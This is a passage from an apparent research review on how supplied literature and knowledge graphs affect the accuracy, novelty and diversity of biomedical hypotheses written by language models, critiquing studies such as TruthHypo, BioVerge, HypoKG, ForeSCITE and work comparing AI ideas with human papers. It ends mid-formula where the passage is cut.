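Xiong and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write five candidate answers to each TruthHypo question and kept the one with the highest groundedness score. When the model had both papers and the graph, this raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 63.4%. That is higher than GPT-4o's accuracy without either source, but below the 67.0% GPT-4o reached with both.

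When GPT-4o mini had no outside sources, choosing among its answers by groundedness gave 59.8% accuracy, and taking its most common answer gave 61.9%. The second method also takes less computation because it needs no literature search.

In a second test, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a description of each background, along with papers and the graph, and let it write five hypotheses freely. For each background, they paired the best-grounded hypothesis with the worst-grounded one, then kept the 54 pairs with a large gap between their groundedness scores. The better-grounded hypotheses scored 84% on average and the others 41%. Two experts then picked the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true. They chose the better-grounded one 59% of the time, and GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, chose it 61% of the time.

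The preference is modest given how far apart the scores were. The reported p-value, 0.027, fits a one-sided test that treats the choices as 108 independent observations, but there were only 54 pairs. If the better-grounded hypothesis won 32 of the 54, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.1. The experts judged how likely the hypotheses seemed, and nobody tested whether they were true.

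### Why groundedness favors restatement

A restatement of known facts can get a perfect score, but a hypothesis that contains a new conclusion can't, because the new conclusion counts as an unsupported claim.

| Candidate | Supported claims | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blockers reduce attacks, with four true and published reasons | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Fish oil will reduce attacks, with four true and published reasons | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
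| Calcium channel blockers reduce attacks, with three published reasons and one invented one | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

The highest-scoring hypothesis is the standard treatment. The score also cannot distinguish the fish oil hypothesis, which a researcher would want from the system, from a familiar statement that contains a hallucination.

The penalty shrinks as the model adds supported premises. A hypothesis with m supported premises and one new conclusion scores m/(m + 1), so it gets 0.5 with one premise, 0.8 with four, and 0.9 with nine. A model could raise its score from 0.8 to 0.9 by adding five well-known facts, such as that cold brings on attacks.

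Choosing among several candidates makes the bias stronger. If each of five candidates has a 20% chance of being a fully supported restatement, the chance that at least one is a restatement is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all the others contain new conclusions, the system will pick a restatement about two times out of three, even though only a fifth of candidates are restatements on average.

TruthHypo largely hides this bias because it asks about pairs that the earlier graph doesn't connect, so a known relation would not answer its questions. The bias matters more when a system writes hypotheses freely, as in the test with 54 pairs. It could have improved groundedness's result there, since experts asked to pick the statement more likely to be true have good reason to pick one that is already established.

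Leaving the conclusion out of the count would remove the penalty. The fish oil hypothesis and the restatement would then both score 1.0, and the system would need another way to rank the new idea higher.

### BioVerge

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*, ran a similar test on diabetes and got different results. They collected 177 relations that papers first reported in 2024 and gave GPT-4o mini evidence from before that year. The model had to choose the relation between two entities from twelve types, such as "treat", "cause" or "inhibit", though not every type applies to every pair.

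| Evidence | Correct relation |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
| Recorded relations from a database | 32.2% |
| Articles | 43.4% |
| Best agent, searching both | 38.4% |

In this test, articles improved accuracy and recorded relations reduced it. In TruthHypo, GPT-4o mini became less accurate with papers, and the graph made almost no difference. The two tests may disagree partly by chance, since the gain from articles here amounts to about 12 more correct answers out of 177 questions. The version given articles also proposed a relation already in the database more often than the other three did, though only about 7% of the time.

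When the agent had to find articles itself, with only article searches available, it named the correct relation 28.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% when the researchers supplied articles directly to the model. Adding a second agent to criticize each proposal didn't help. The two-agent version scored 26.0% when it accepted proposals that the critic rated 30 out of 100 or higher, and 17.5% when it kept revising until the rating reached 90. Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to vague criticism, such as "insufficient evidence", which didn't specify what the first agent should change.

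One of their examples shows how weak the supporting evidence can be. When asked about heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, the agent found no article that covered both. It proposed that heavy metals cause the disease through oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage to cells, and searched for support. The search returned five articles, including one on a species of alga and one on a laboratory worm. The agent acknowledged that none of them linked heavy metals to retinopathy, but still called the idea plausible and rated it 75 out of 100.

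### Tests with newer models

TruthHypo and BioVerge used models from 2024, but two tests from 2026 cover newer ones. The first, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), asked models to predict scientific advances that came after their training. The questions span eight fields, and about two-fifths of the advances are in biology and medicine. The models answered a sample of the questions both with and without a web search limited to earlier information.

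Some questions asked whether a specific result would appear by a given date, and others asked the same about an altered version that had not come true. Multiple-choice questions asked which of four approaches would lead to the advance. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the search.

| Model | Real results | Altered results | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
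| GPT-5.4 | +17.2 | −16.2 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +5.0 | −0.7 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +7.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 |

GPT-5.4 got better at recognizing real results and worse at rejecting false ones by nearly the same amount, as would be expected if reading related work made it more likely to answer yes whatever the question. The GPT-5.4 figures are rough because they rest on only about 50 to 100 questions of each type. Wu, Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier information consistently improves forecasting, but the results support that only for some types of question.

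A lack of evidence does not fully explain the errors. People given the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI research answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice ones correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. Some may have half-remembered the results, although they were told to skip any they recognized.

The second test is closer to medicine. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned about 8,000 abstracts from December 2025 and January 2026 into questions, most about biological mechanisms. GPT-5-Mini did not improve significantly when it could search earlier PubMed papers. The researchers think the search mostly returned facts the model had already learned. GPT-5-Mini did improve when used in agents that searched and reasoned over several steps, but the stronger GPT-5.2 beat those agents even without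 searching.

The wrong answers often resembled textbook biology. One question was how the hormone melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. A model answered with general properties of melatonin, such as its antioxidant effect, and missed the specific changes in gene activity that the new study had found. A groundedness filter would probably have rated that answer above the correct one, because earlier papers support the general properties but not the new findings.

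Retrieval has a clearer advantage when somebody has already published the answer. *DeepEvidence* (2026) describes an agent that runs on GPT-5 and searches biomedical knowledge graphs over many steps. The agent scored 80% on questions about published findings, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a literature search. The questions test whether a system can find and combine known results, so a high score does not show that the agent's hypotheses would be right.

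Evidence can also help a model choose between hypotheses that researchers have already proposed. Moore and colleagues repeated their peptic ulcer comparison on four other past disputes. In all five, OpenAI's o3 favored the right side when given abstracts from at least five years before the dispute was settled. For cervical cancer, it favored a herpes virus when given abstracts from 1975 and human papillomavirus when given abstracts from 1983, the year Harald zur Hausen and colleagues proposed that virus as the cause. The US National Institutes of Health accepted their proposal in 1996.

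The 1975 result suggests that the model relied on the abstracts rather than its training data, which would have included the right answer. But the method needs abstracts that mention both the disease and the proposed cause or treatment. In 1986, a search for fish oil and Raynaud's would have found few or no such abstracts, and the method gives a neutral score of 50 when it has none to compare.

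## What evidence does to the novelty of a single hypothesis

*HypoKG* is probably the most direct biomedical test so far of whether evidence makes a hypothesis less original. Researchers at the University of Georgia had models write whole hypotheses about enzymes and rare diseases, and varied how much evidence they gave each model. Accuracy tests such as TruthHypo give models little chance to be original, because the model only picks an answer from a short list.

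### 550 paths from enzymes to rare diseases

The researchers merged three databases of human biochemistry into a knowledge graph with 17,449 items and 31,709 links. A program searched the graph for paths that lead from an enzyme to a rare disease through other genes, reactions and metabolic pathways. The researchers kept 550 of these paths, chosen for variety. Each is like Swanson's chain, but with several middle terms instead of one. For nearly all of the 550, PubMed had no paper that mentioned both the enzyme and the disease.

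Three experts reviewed the paths and rejected none, but they judged only about 40% to be directly supported at every step. The other paths included items that the databases link to very many others, so some of their steps may mean little. The researchers kept these paths to see how models reason from incomplete evidence.

Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and the medical model MedGemma-27B, wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four conditions:

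- *Enzyme only.* The model received the enzyme's name and had to link it to a disease of its choice.
- *Enzyme and disease.* The model received the names at both ends of the path but nothing in between.
- *Full path, compressed.* The model received the whole path, with instructions to build a hypothesis around its most meaningful step.
- *Full path, interpreted.* The model received the whole path and first wrote a short explanation of which steps were strong and which were weak.

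That makes 550 × 6 × 4 = 13,200 hypotheses. LLM judges scored each one from 1 to 5 on relevance to the assigned enzyme and disease, specificity of the mechanism, testability, novelty, and fit to evidence, which the researchers call evidence proportionality, for a total between 5 and 25. Fit to evidence measures whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence the model had. Unlike with a groundedness score, a new conclusion can earn full marks if the hypothesis presents it as tentative.

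### One path under different conditions

One example path runs from CDO1, an enzyme that helps break down the amino acid cysteine, through a metabolic pathway to the enzyme AGXT, and then to the disease primary hyperoxaluria type 1. Patients with this disease lack working AGXT, so their livers make too much oxalate. The link between AGXT and the disease is textbook knowledge, but the link from CDO1 is weak.

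The table shows hypotheses that the researchers scored as examples for the judges. The enzyme-only example comes from a different path, which leads from the enzyme glutathione reductase to aminoacylase-1 deficiency.

| What the model received | Hypothesis | Novelty | Fit to evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only (other path) | Too little glutathione reductase in the retina contributes to age-related macular degeneration | 3 | 1 | 11 |
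| Enzyme and disease | Without CDO1, cysteine builds up and forms a precursor of oxalate, which worsens the disease | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Full path (textbook answer) | Mutations in AGXT cause the disease | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Full path (interpreted) | The less active AGXT is, the more oxalate cells make | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Full path (best answer) | Loss of CDO1 may worsen the disease, perhaps by reducing the supply of a form of vitamin B6 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

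The textbook answer is correct, but it leaves out CDO1, the only new part of the problem. Five of the six biochemistry experts who helped design the scoring called one such hypothesis trivial or just textbook knowledge.

The hypothesis written from the enzyme and disease alone makes almost the same prediction as the best answer, that liver cells without AGXT will make more oxalate if they also lose CDO1. The best answer proposes a different mechanism, words it as a possibility, and adds a test in which vitamin B6 should partly reverse the effect. A model therefore doesn't need to see the path to reach the new prediction. Likewise, a model given only the words "fish oil" and "Raynaud's" could propose the right treatment without mentioning blood viscosity.

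### Higher novelty without the path

The table shows the average scores for all six models.

| Criterion | Enzyme only | Enzyme and disease | Full path, compressed | Full path, interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.01 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| Mechanism | 3.09 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| Testability | 4.04 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 3.42 |
| Novelty | 2.74 | 3.58 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Fit to evidence | 1.55 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
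| Total | 12.43 | 16.68 | 15.14 | 14.96 |

Models that saw only the enzyme and disease scored higher than models that saw the full path on everything except fit to evidence. Novelty accounts for about half the difference in total score. All six models scored lower on novelty with the compressed path than with the enzyme and disease alone, by 0.49 points (Qwen3-235B) to 0.95 points (Llama-3.3-70B).

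The improvement in fit to evidence was smaller and less consistent. Fit rose by 0.75 points for GPT-4o but fell slightly for Llama-3.3-70B and for BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model. GPT-4o was also the only model scored by a different main judge, because the researchers did not let a model score its own work. Without GPT-4o, the average improvement drops from 0.23 to 0.12.

The full path had a higher total score only for paths with four crossings between different kinds of information, such as from a metabolic pathway to a disease mechanism. For those paths, the compressed path scored 17.81, compared with 16.53 for the enzyme and disease alone. On longer paths, models tended to focus on one strong step and ignore the enzyme or the disease.

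Human experts saw a much larger improvement in fit. For each of 55 paths, three experts scored four hypotheses, one from each condition, without knowing which condition each came from. Hypotheses written from the compressed path scored 3.48, those from the interpreted path 3.18, those from the enzyme and disease 2.11, and those from the enzyme alone 1.00. On 50 of the 55 paths, all three experts flagged the hypothesis written from the enzyme and disease as making speculative leaps.

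The experts did not score novelty, so the finding that evidence reduces novelty rests only on the LLM judges. Both the experts' and the LLM judges' assessments support the finding that evidence restrains speculation.

### Shuffling the path

A model might ignore the path and write its hypothesis from the two names at the ends. To test for this, the researchers took the 518 paths with at least three items in the middle and scrambled those items, so that the sequence no longer made biological sense. For example, a path that ran from an enzyme through B, C and D to a disease might run through D, B and C instead.

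| Score | Real path | Shuffled path |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to evidence, compressed | 2.81 | 2.01 |
| Fit to evidence, interpreted | 2.73 | 2.13 |
| Novelty, compressed | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| Novelty, interpreted | 2.65 | 2.76 |

Fit to evidence fell sharply when the steps were shuffled, so the models were using their order. The exception was BioMistral-7B. Its fit barely changed with the interpreted path, which suggests that it was not using the order. The shuffled paths also produced a worse fit than the 2.58 that models reached with no path. A misleading path may therefore be worse than none, although the judges applied different rules to hypotheses written with and without a path.

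Novelty did not differ significantly between the real and shuffled versions. The researchers conclude that the structure of a path affects how well a hypothesis is grounded but not how creative it is. But both versions list the same items and use the same instructions, so comparing them cannot show why novelty was lower with a path than without one.

The instructions may be part of the reason. The prompt that gave only the enzyme and disease required a link between them. The compressed prompt included instructions to focus on one step and ignore weak links. The interpreted prompt included an instruction not to "feel pressure to connect" the enzyme to the disease if a stronger claim lay elsewhere in the path. Since almost nobody had published on the pairs, a model that followed this advice could easily discard the newest part of the hypothesis, as the textbook answer about AGXT did. A cleaner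 experiment would use the same prompt with and without the path, but *HypoKG* does not include this comparison.

### Drifting to familiar diseases

Models that received only the enzyme scored 2.74 for novelty, about the same as models that received the full path, so taking away the evidence does not by itself make a model original. The high scores came when models received a pair that was found using the graph and mostly overlooked in the literature. Without such a pair, they usually chose common, heavily studied conditions, most often fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes.

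The hypotheses' relevance score of 1.01 exaggerates the problem, because nobody had told the model which disease the judges expected. The diseases it chose are more revealing, because they show that it fell back on a familiar topic. A reader would see little sign of this in the hypotheses themselves, which were specific and had the highest testability score of any condition. The model's training had anchored it, as supplied papers can.

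Models may drift partly because they know little about rare diseases. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, asked six models for the typical symptoms and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. They compared each list of symptoms with one compiled by experts, dividing the number of symptoms the two lists shared by the number of distinct symptoms across both. Two lists of 20 symptoms that share three would score 3/37, or 0.08. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. The models did better on genes, and the best one recalled more than 60% of those known.

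A similar pattern appears when models suggest which gene is causing a patient's illness. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, GPT-4 put FOXG1 among its top ten suggestions in 22% of the experiments, although FOXG1 was not the diagnosed gene for any patient. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 never suggested 88 of the 165 genes that doctors had diagnosed.

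Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, also found that language models favored well-studied genes, even when given lists of 5, 25 or 50 candidates. They reduced this bias by splitting the longer lists into random groups of five, so that a little-studied gene was compared with only four others at a time. The model estimated each gene's probability within its group, and they averaged the estimates over repeated rounds.

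The models in these three studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may contain more information about rare diseases. The tendency probably matters less in diagnosis, where a common cause is often the right guess, than in a search for overlooked ideas.

### Other measurements of the trade-off

*Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024) found a similar trade-off earlier, though less consistently. Human experts scored hypotheses from 0 to 3. When GPT-3.5 was given five examples from the literature chosen for their similarity to the topic, its hypotheses' score for verifiability (how easily someone could test the idea) rose from 2.08 to 2.62, and their novelty fell from 1.54 to 1.31. Similar examples also lowered the novelty of Llama-2-70B's hypotheses from 1.77 to 1.38, but five random examples raised it to 2.15. For PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, similar examples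 raised novelty.

These scores are rough. All the averages are multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests about 13 ratings per condition. If so, GPT-3.5's novelty score fell by a total of three points across all the ratings.

In BioVerge, the diabetes test, evidence reduced novelty much less. Yang, Ma and colleagues had a language model score, out of 100, how much each hypothesis differed from earlier articles about the same entities. GPT-4o mini's hypotheses averaged 65.1 with no evidence and 63.4 with articles, while individual scores varied by about 20 points around these averages. The model also named the correct relation more often with articles. In machine learning, Wang and colleagues found that the method of choosing papers made little difference to the average novelty of single ideas.

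The drop in novelty may be larger in *HypoKG* because of how its judges assessed it. They relied on what they knew and did not search for earlier papers. They also saw the path beside every hypothesis, including those written without it, so they may have seen a hypothesis that followed the path as a restatement and an invented mechanism as new.

The judges also knew what evidence each model had received. Their instructions capped the score for fit to evidence at 3 when a model without the path invented a mechanism and did not admit uncertainty, so part of the difference in fit came from the scoring rule. The experts' blind ratings are better evidence, although the interpreted prompt asked for a separate rationale, and that format could have shown the experts which condition they were rating.

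### Whether the lost novelty was worth having

Some of the novelty that models lost with the full path was probably real. The textbook answer about AGXT, for example, replaced an unexplored link with a fact that specialists already know. Some of it was probably speculation, since the experts objected to nearly all the hypotheses written without a path. *HypoKG* does not report how often experts flagged the hypotheses that scored highest on novelty, so the real and speculative parts cannot be separated. Speculative hypotheses could also be true, and nobody tested any of the hypotheses in a laboratory.

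One way to separate useful novelty from speculation is to see what researchers publish afterward. Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, did this with a system called ForeSCITE. It converts the conclusions of about three million papers, published up to March 2023, into lists of numbers with an embedding model and sorts them into 407 subjects. For each subject, it finds the direction that best separates older conclusions from newer ones. It then moves an existing conclusion in that direction:

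new position = old position + α × direction

The number α sets how far the conclusion moves. For example, a conclusion at (0.6, 0.8) that moves in the direction (1, 0) with an α of 0.25 ends up at (0.85, 0.8). A language model trained to turn such positions back into sentences then writes the hypothesis.

The researchers extracted every pair of biomedical terms, such as a drug and a disease, that occurred together in a hypothesis. Larger values of α produced more pairs that were absent from the earlier literature, but the share of pairs that were both new and present in later papers peaked at about 2%, at intermediate values of α.

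Random new pairs, weighted toward well-studied terms, appeared in later papers 0.69% of the time. Comparing this with ForeSCITE's 2% understates ForeSCITE's advantage, because the 2% is a share of all its pairs, including those already known. Both figures are low partly because the later papers covered less than two and a half years and researchers test only a fraction of plausible ideas. A match shows only that two terms appeared in the same published conclusion, which could report that the drug did not work.

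Chang and colleagues also had ForeSCITE write 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which uses a patient's own engineered immune cells to attack cancer. GPT-5 rated 240 of them as highly novel, but two cell biologists who reviewed those judged only 37 (15%) to be both novel and plausible. The study does not show how many of the other 203 were already known and how many were implausible, but a high novelty score from an LLM judge was a poor guide to what the experts valued. The same caution applies to the novelty scores in *HypoKG*.

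ForeSCITE went a modest step beyond the literature when it proposed treating synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, with CAR-T cells that carry a receptor called NKG2D. Before the cutoff, researchers had reported that NKG2D-based therapies worked against bone and liver cancers, and others had aimed CAR-T cells at different targets in synovial sarcoma, but nobody had published the combination. In June 2026, another team reported that this treatment controlled synovial sarcoma tumors in mice. Chang and colleagues chose this example knowing the later result, so it does not indicate how often such steps succeed.

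## How supplied papers narrow the range of ideas

*HypoKG* scored hypotheses one at a time, so its results do not show how much a set of hypotheses varies. Two large 2026 studies measured the range of whole sets of ideas. One compared ideas generated with and without supplied papers, but only in machine learning. The other compared AI ideas with human papers in medicine and 11 other fields, but it supplied papers to every AI system.

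### Ideas with and without papers

In the machine learning study, Wang and colleagues applied their five ways of choosing papers to 15 topics. For each topic, each method produced ten sets of eight papers, and a model wrote five ideas from each set, or 50 ideas per method. In a sixth condition, the model received only the name of the topic and again wrote 50 ideas. Ten models did this, for a total of 45,000 ideas. Each idea had a title and four parts: the problem, the central idea, the method, and a plan for testing it.

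The main results come from four 2025 models that anyone can download. All the supplied papers date from 2026, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

The researchers measured diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs of ideas. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is near 0 for two ideas with the same meaning and larger for less similar ideas.

Ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers, depending on how the researchers chose the papers. When they pooled all 50 ideas from the ten different sets of papers, the ideas from four of the five selection methods were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than ideas written without papers. The fifth method, which builds a chain of papers through time, produced ideas that were 0.8% less diverse.

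### How papers can narrow one set and widen the total

An invented example shows how both results can hold. A model writes five ideas from a set of papers on drugs for Raynaud's and five more from a set on the nerves of the hand. On average, ideas from the same set are 0.2 apart and ideas from different sets are 0.5 apart. Ten ideas the model writes without papers are 0.3 apart on average.

Ten ideas make 45 pairs. In 20 of these pairs both ideas come from the same set, and in the other 25 they come from different sets. The average distance is

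(20 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.5) / 45 = 16.5 / 45 = 0.37

Each group of five ideas is narrower than the ideas written without papers (0.2 against 0.30), but all ten together are wider (0.37).

This works only if the sets of papers differ enough. If both sets were about drugs, and ideas from different sets were only 0.35 apart, the average would be 12.75/45, or 0.28, which is lower than the average without papers. The chain method probably had this problem. The average distance between the centers of its sets was 0.046, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other methods.

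The pooled figure also depends on the number of sets. With ten sets of five ideas, 1,125 of the 1,225 pairs (92%) join ideas from different sets, so the figure depends almost entirely on how far apart the sets are. A researcher who runs a system once, with one search, gets a narrower range of ideas than one who runs it ten times with different papers.

The results also varied by topic, which the averages don't show. On the topic closest to medicine (applications to neuroscience, cognitive science and the physical sciences), all five methods raised the quality scores but reduced diversity, apparently even in the pooled ideas. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, all five increased diversity and lowered the quality scores. The increase in pooled diversity may therefore not carry over to medicine.

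An LLM judge also scored ideas generated with papers slightly higher for significance (7.13 to 7.29 out of 10, against 7.05 without papers) and lower for feasibility (5.47 to 5.84, against 6.06). These scores are a rough guide, because the judge's quality ratings of 20 ideas correlated only weakly (0.31) with the average ratings of three PhD students.

The diversity figures also have a weakness, because they compare texts using an embedding model's representation of their meaning. Proposals to test the same drug would count as somewhat different if they emphasized different symptoms, and proposals with opposite predictions could count as nearly the same.

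### Tracing an idea to particular papers

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each of the eight papers influenced each idea. Their method works by removing one paper at a time:

1. The model writes an idea from all eight papers.
2. The researchers remove one paper and run the model over the same text again. At each word, they compare the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next word with the paper and without it.
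3. They measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ and average the result over each part of the idea.
4. They do the same for the other seven papers, then convert the eight scores into shares that add up to 100%. The paper with the largest share is the *leading paper* for that part.

The measure of difference in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

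JS = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible words. Suppose a proposal has reached the words "we will treat patients with". With all eight papers, the model gives a 60% chance to "nifedipine", a calcium channel blocker, and 40% to everything else. Without one of the papers, the chances are 20% and 80%. Treating "everything else" as a single word, M is 40% and 60%, and the divergence is 0.12. It would be 0 if removing the paper changed nothing, and it can never exceed 1.

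In 79.3% of the ideas, only one or two papers led the four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper led all four. The same papers also tended to lead across different ideas. When a model wrote 20 ideas from one set of eight papers, 38.7% to 43.2% of the pairs of ideas had the same leading paper for a given part, compared with the 12.5% expected if each paper were equally likely to lead.

In one example, Gemma 4 wrote five ideas from the same eight papers. One paper described TraceRouter, a method for making AI models safer by blocking the internal pathways that carry harmful content. TraceRouter was central to four of the five ideas. One of those four was to apply its approach to the type of language model described in another of the papers.

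Groups of ideas with more varied leading papers were also more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70. This does not show that making a model use different papers would widen its ideas. The variety of ideas could instead explain the variety of papers, because an idea on a different subject will naturally draw on a different paper.

The order of the papers strongly affected how much influence each one had. Even when the researchers shuffled the eight papers, the one listed first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, and no other position received more than 16.4%. Doubling the length of a paper's title and abstract added 4.6 percentage points to its share. Depending on the selection method, the first paper is the one closest to the topic, the most cited, the core paper or the oldest. The choice of method therefore affects both which papers the model sees and which of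 them has the most influence.

The scores correlate modestly with human ratings of the same influence (0.45), but the human raters agreed with one another even less (0.36). Removing papers one at a time can also hide an influence that two papers share. If two of the eight papers report trials of nifedipine, removing either one may change little because the other remains, so both could get low scores.

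### Smaller gains with newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from other years. The table shows the pooled score with papers minus the score without them, averaged over the five methods. A positive number means papers helped.

| Effect of papers | 2024 models | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, Gemma and Qwen | +0.016 | +0.029 | −0.005 |
| Diversity, four model families | Not tested | +0.015 | −0.015 |
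| Quality, Gemma and Qwen | −0.129 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| Quality, four model families | Not tested | −0.169 | +0.081 |

The gain in diversity from supplying papers disappeared mainly because the newer models wrote more varied ideas without papers, while their diversity with papers barely changed. The effect on quality improved because average quality fell less with papers (0.09 points) than without them (0.34 points) between 2025 and 2026.

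The effect of supplied papers on diversity fell by 0.060 for GLM and 0.049 for Qwen, but rose by 0.007 for Nemotron. Four model families are too few to predict the effect in future models.

Three proprietary models still produced more varied ideas when given different sets of papers. The table shows how diverse their ideas were.

| Model | No papers | Same eight papers | Ten different sets |
|---|---|---|---|
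| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.215 to 0.230 | 0.308 to 0.342 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.226 to 0.261 | 0.359 to 0.400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.266 to 0.279 | 0.332 to 0.378 |

Ideas generated from the same papers were 16% to 28% less diverse than ideas generated without papers, a larger drop than for the four open 2025 models. The table leaves out the method based on shared terms and co-citation because, for all three models, its pooled diversity was almost the same as its diversity within sets. That would happen if the ten sets contained nearly the same papers. However, this method was among the four that raised pooled diversity for the 2025 models.

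The narrowing also persisted with reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. With reasoning turned on, the four 2026 open models' ideas from the same set of papers were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than their ideas without papers. For four of the methods, pooling ideas from different sets of papers produced only 2.5% to 5.9% more diversity than using no papers. Reasoning raised average quality from 5.71 to 6.04 out of 10 but slightly lowered overall diversity, from 0.424 to 0.413.

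### AI ideas and human papers in 12 fields

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated research ideas with published research. They used shared references to group papers into 155 research areas, nine of them in medicine, including pancreatic cancer, metabolic syndrome and infectious disease. In each run, an AI system received the titles and abstracts of five seed papers from one area and wrote a research idea. They tested five systems, each with four open models and, on a smaller sample, GPT-5.4. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

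The researchers measured *breadth*, the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area. Wang and colleagues used the same calculation to measure diversity. The human baseline was a random sample of the seed papers, one for each idea.

They also measured how far each idea was from its five seed papers, using the cosine distance between the idea's embedding and the average of the seeds' embeddings. For comparison, they measured the same distance for later human-written papers that cited at least one of the seeds.

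| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| ResearchAgent (plans in stages, with a check at each) | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| The AI Scientist (revises its own idea over several rounds) | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist (ranks competing hypotheses in a tournament) | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory (discussion between two agents) | 0.541 | 0.382 |
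| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers and stayed closer to the seed papers. This held for every system and model, although the prompts asked for novelty and one asked for something "unlike anything seen before". Using several systems or models increased breadth only a little. Ideas from different systems were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, both below the human figure.

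A language model then compared each idea with its five seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was not in the seed papers, while 90.4% included a new method. These labels are fairly rough, since three models that repeated the task all agreed on 74% of the question labels. There is also no comparable figure for human researchers, many of whom apply new methods to old questions.

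In medicine, an old question can still lead to an important hypothesis. Researchers were already asking what helps people with Raynaud's when Swanson proposed fish oil in 1986, so his hypothesis might well have counted as a new method for an old question.

### The results for medicine

The supplement gives the difference between AI ideas and human papers in each field. Negative numbers mean that the AI ideas scored lower.

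| Measure | Medicine | Range in the other 11 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | −0.025 | −0.047 to +0.008 |
| Distance from seed papers | −0.040 | −0.088 to −0.037 |
| Share of next year's common keywords covered | −0.141 | −0.119 to −0.039 |
| Estimated citation impact | −0.050 | −0.161 to −0.006 |

In medicine, AI ideas were narrower than human papers and closer to the seed papers, but both differences were smaller than in most fields. Only sociology had a smaller gap in distance from the seed papers. The medical figures are best compared with those for other fields, not with the overall results, because Tang and Yang must have calculated or weighted the two differently. The distance gaps for the 12 fields average 0.064, while the overall gap is 0.088.

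Medicine had the largest gap of any field on the third measure. The researchers extracted keywords from human papers published in the year after the seeds, took the most frequent 10%, and checked how many appeared among the AI ideas' keywords. Across all fields, AI ideas covered 28.5% of these frequent keywords, while human papers that cited the seeds covered 36.5%.

Ideas score higher on this measure when they concern topics that become popular the next year. A system looking for overlooked treatments should often propose something else, so a low score is not necessarily a fault. Fish oil, for example, was probably not among the most common medical keywords in 1987.

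The impact estimate is weaker evidence. It averages the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to each idea. When Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, its estimates correlated at only 0.16 with the papers' actual citations.

### Whether the seed papers caused the narrowing

All five systems received seed papers, so Tang and Yang's results cannot show what the same models would have proposed without them. The models may produce similar ideas whatever they read. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of product, business and everyday ideas, which do not depend on research papers. In all five, GPT-3 or GPT-4's ideas were more alike than people's. Both models are old, but the result shows that AI models can produce a narrow range of ideas even without seed papers.

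The differences between systems offer some evidence that the seed papers influence the ideas. According to the main text, the single prompt was the only condition that could not search for more papers, and its ideas stayed closest to the seed papers. This is consistent with wider reading reducing their influence.

But the prompts in the supplement show a search step for only two of the other four systems, The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Agent Laboratory worked from the same five papers in the form of a short literature review. Its prompt also includes an instruction to specify which machine learning models to use, whatever the field. With seed papers about pancreatic cancer, this instruction could make the ideas less like the papers and more like one another. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the seed papers and had the least breadth of any system, which fits that explanation.

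The human papers were also less closely connected to the seeds than the AI ideas were. A later paper had to cite only one of the five seeds, for any reason, while the AI systems received all five as the basis for an idea. For example, a frostbite study that cites a Raynaud's trial for its method of measuring blood flow would qualify, but it would probably lie far from the center of five papers about treating Raynaud's. Such papers may explain part of the gap between 0.322 and 0.410.

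Measuring distance from the center of the seeds also favors some kinds of ideas over others. If every pair of seeds has the same cosine similarity, c, then an exact copy of one seed lies at a distance of

1 − √((1 + 4c) / 5)

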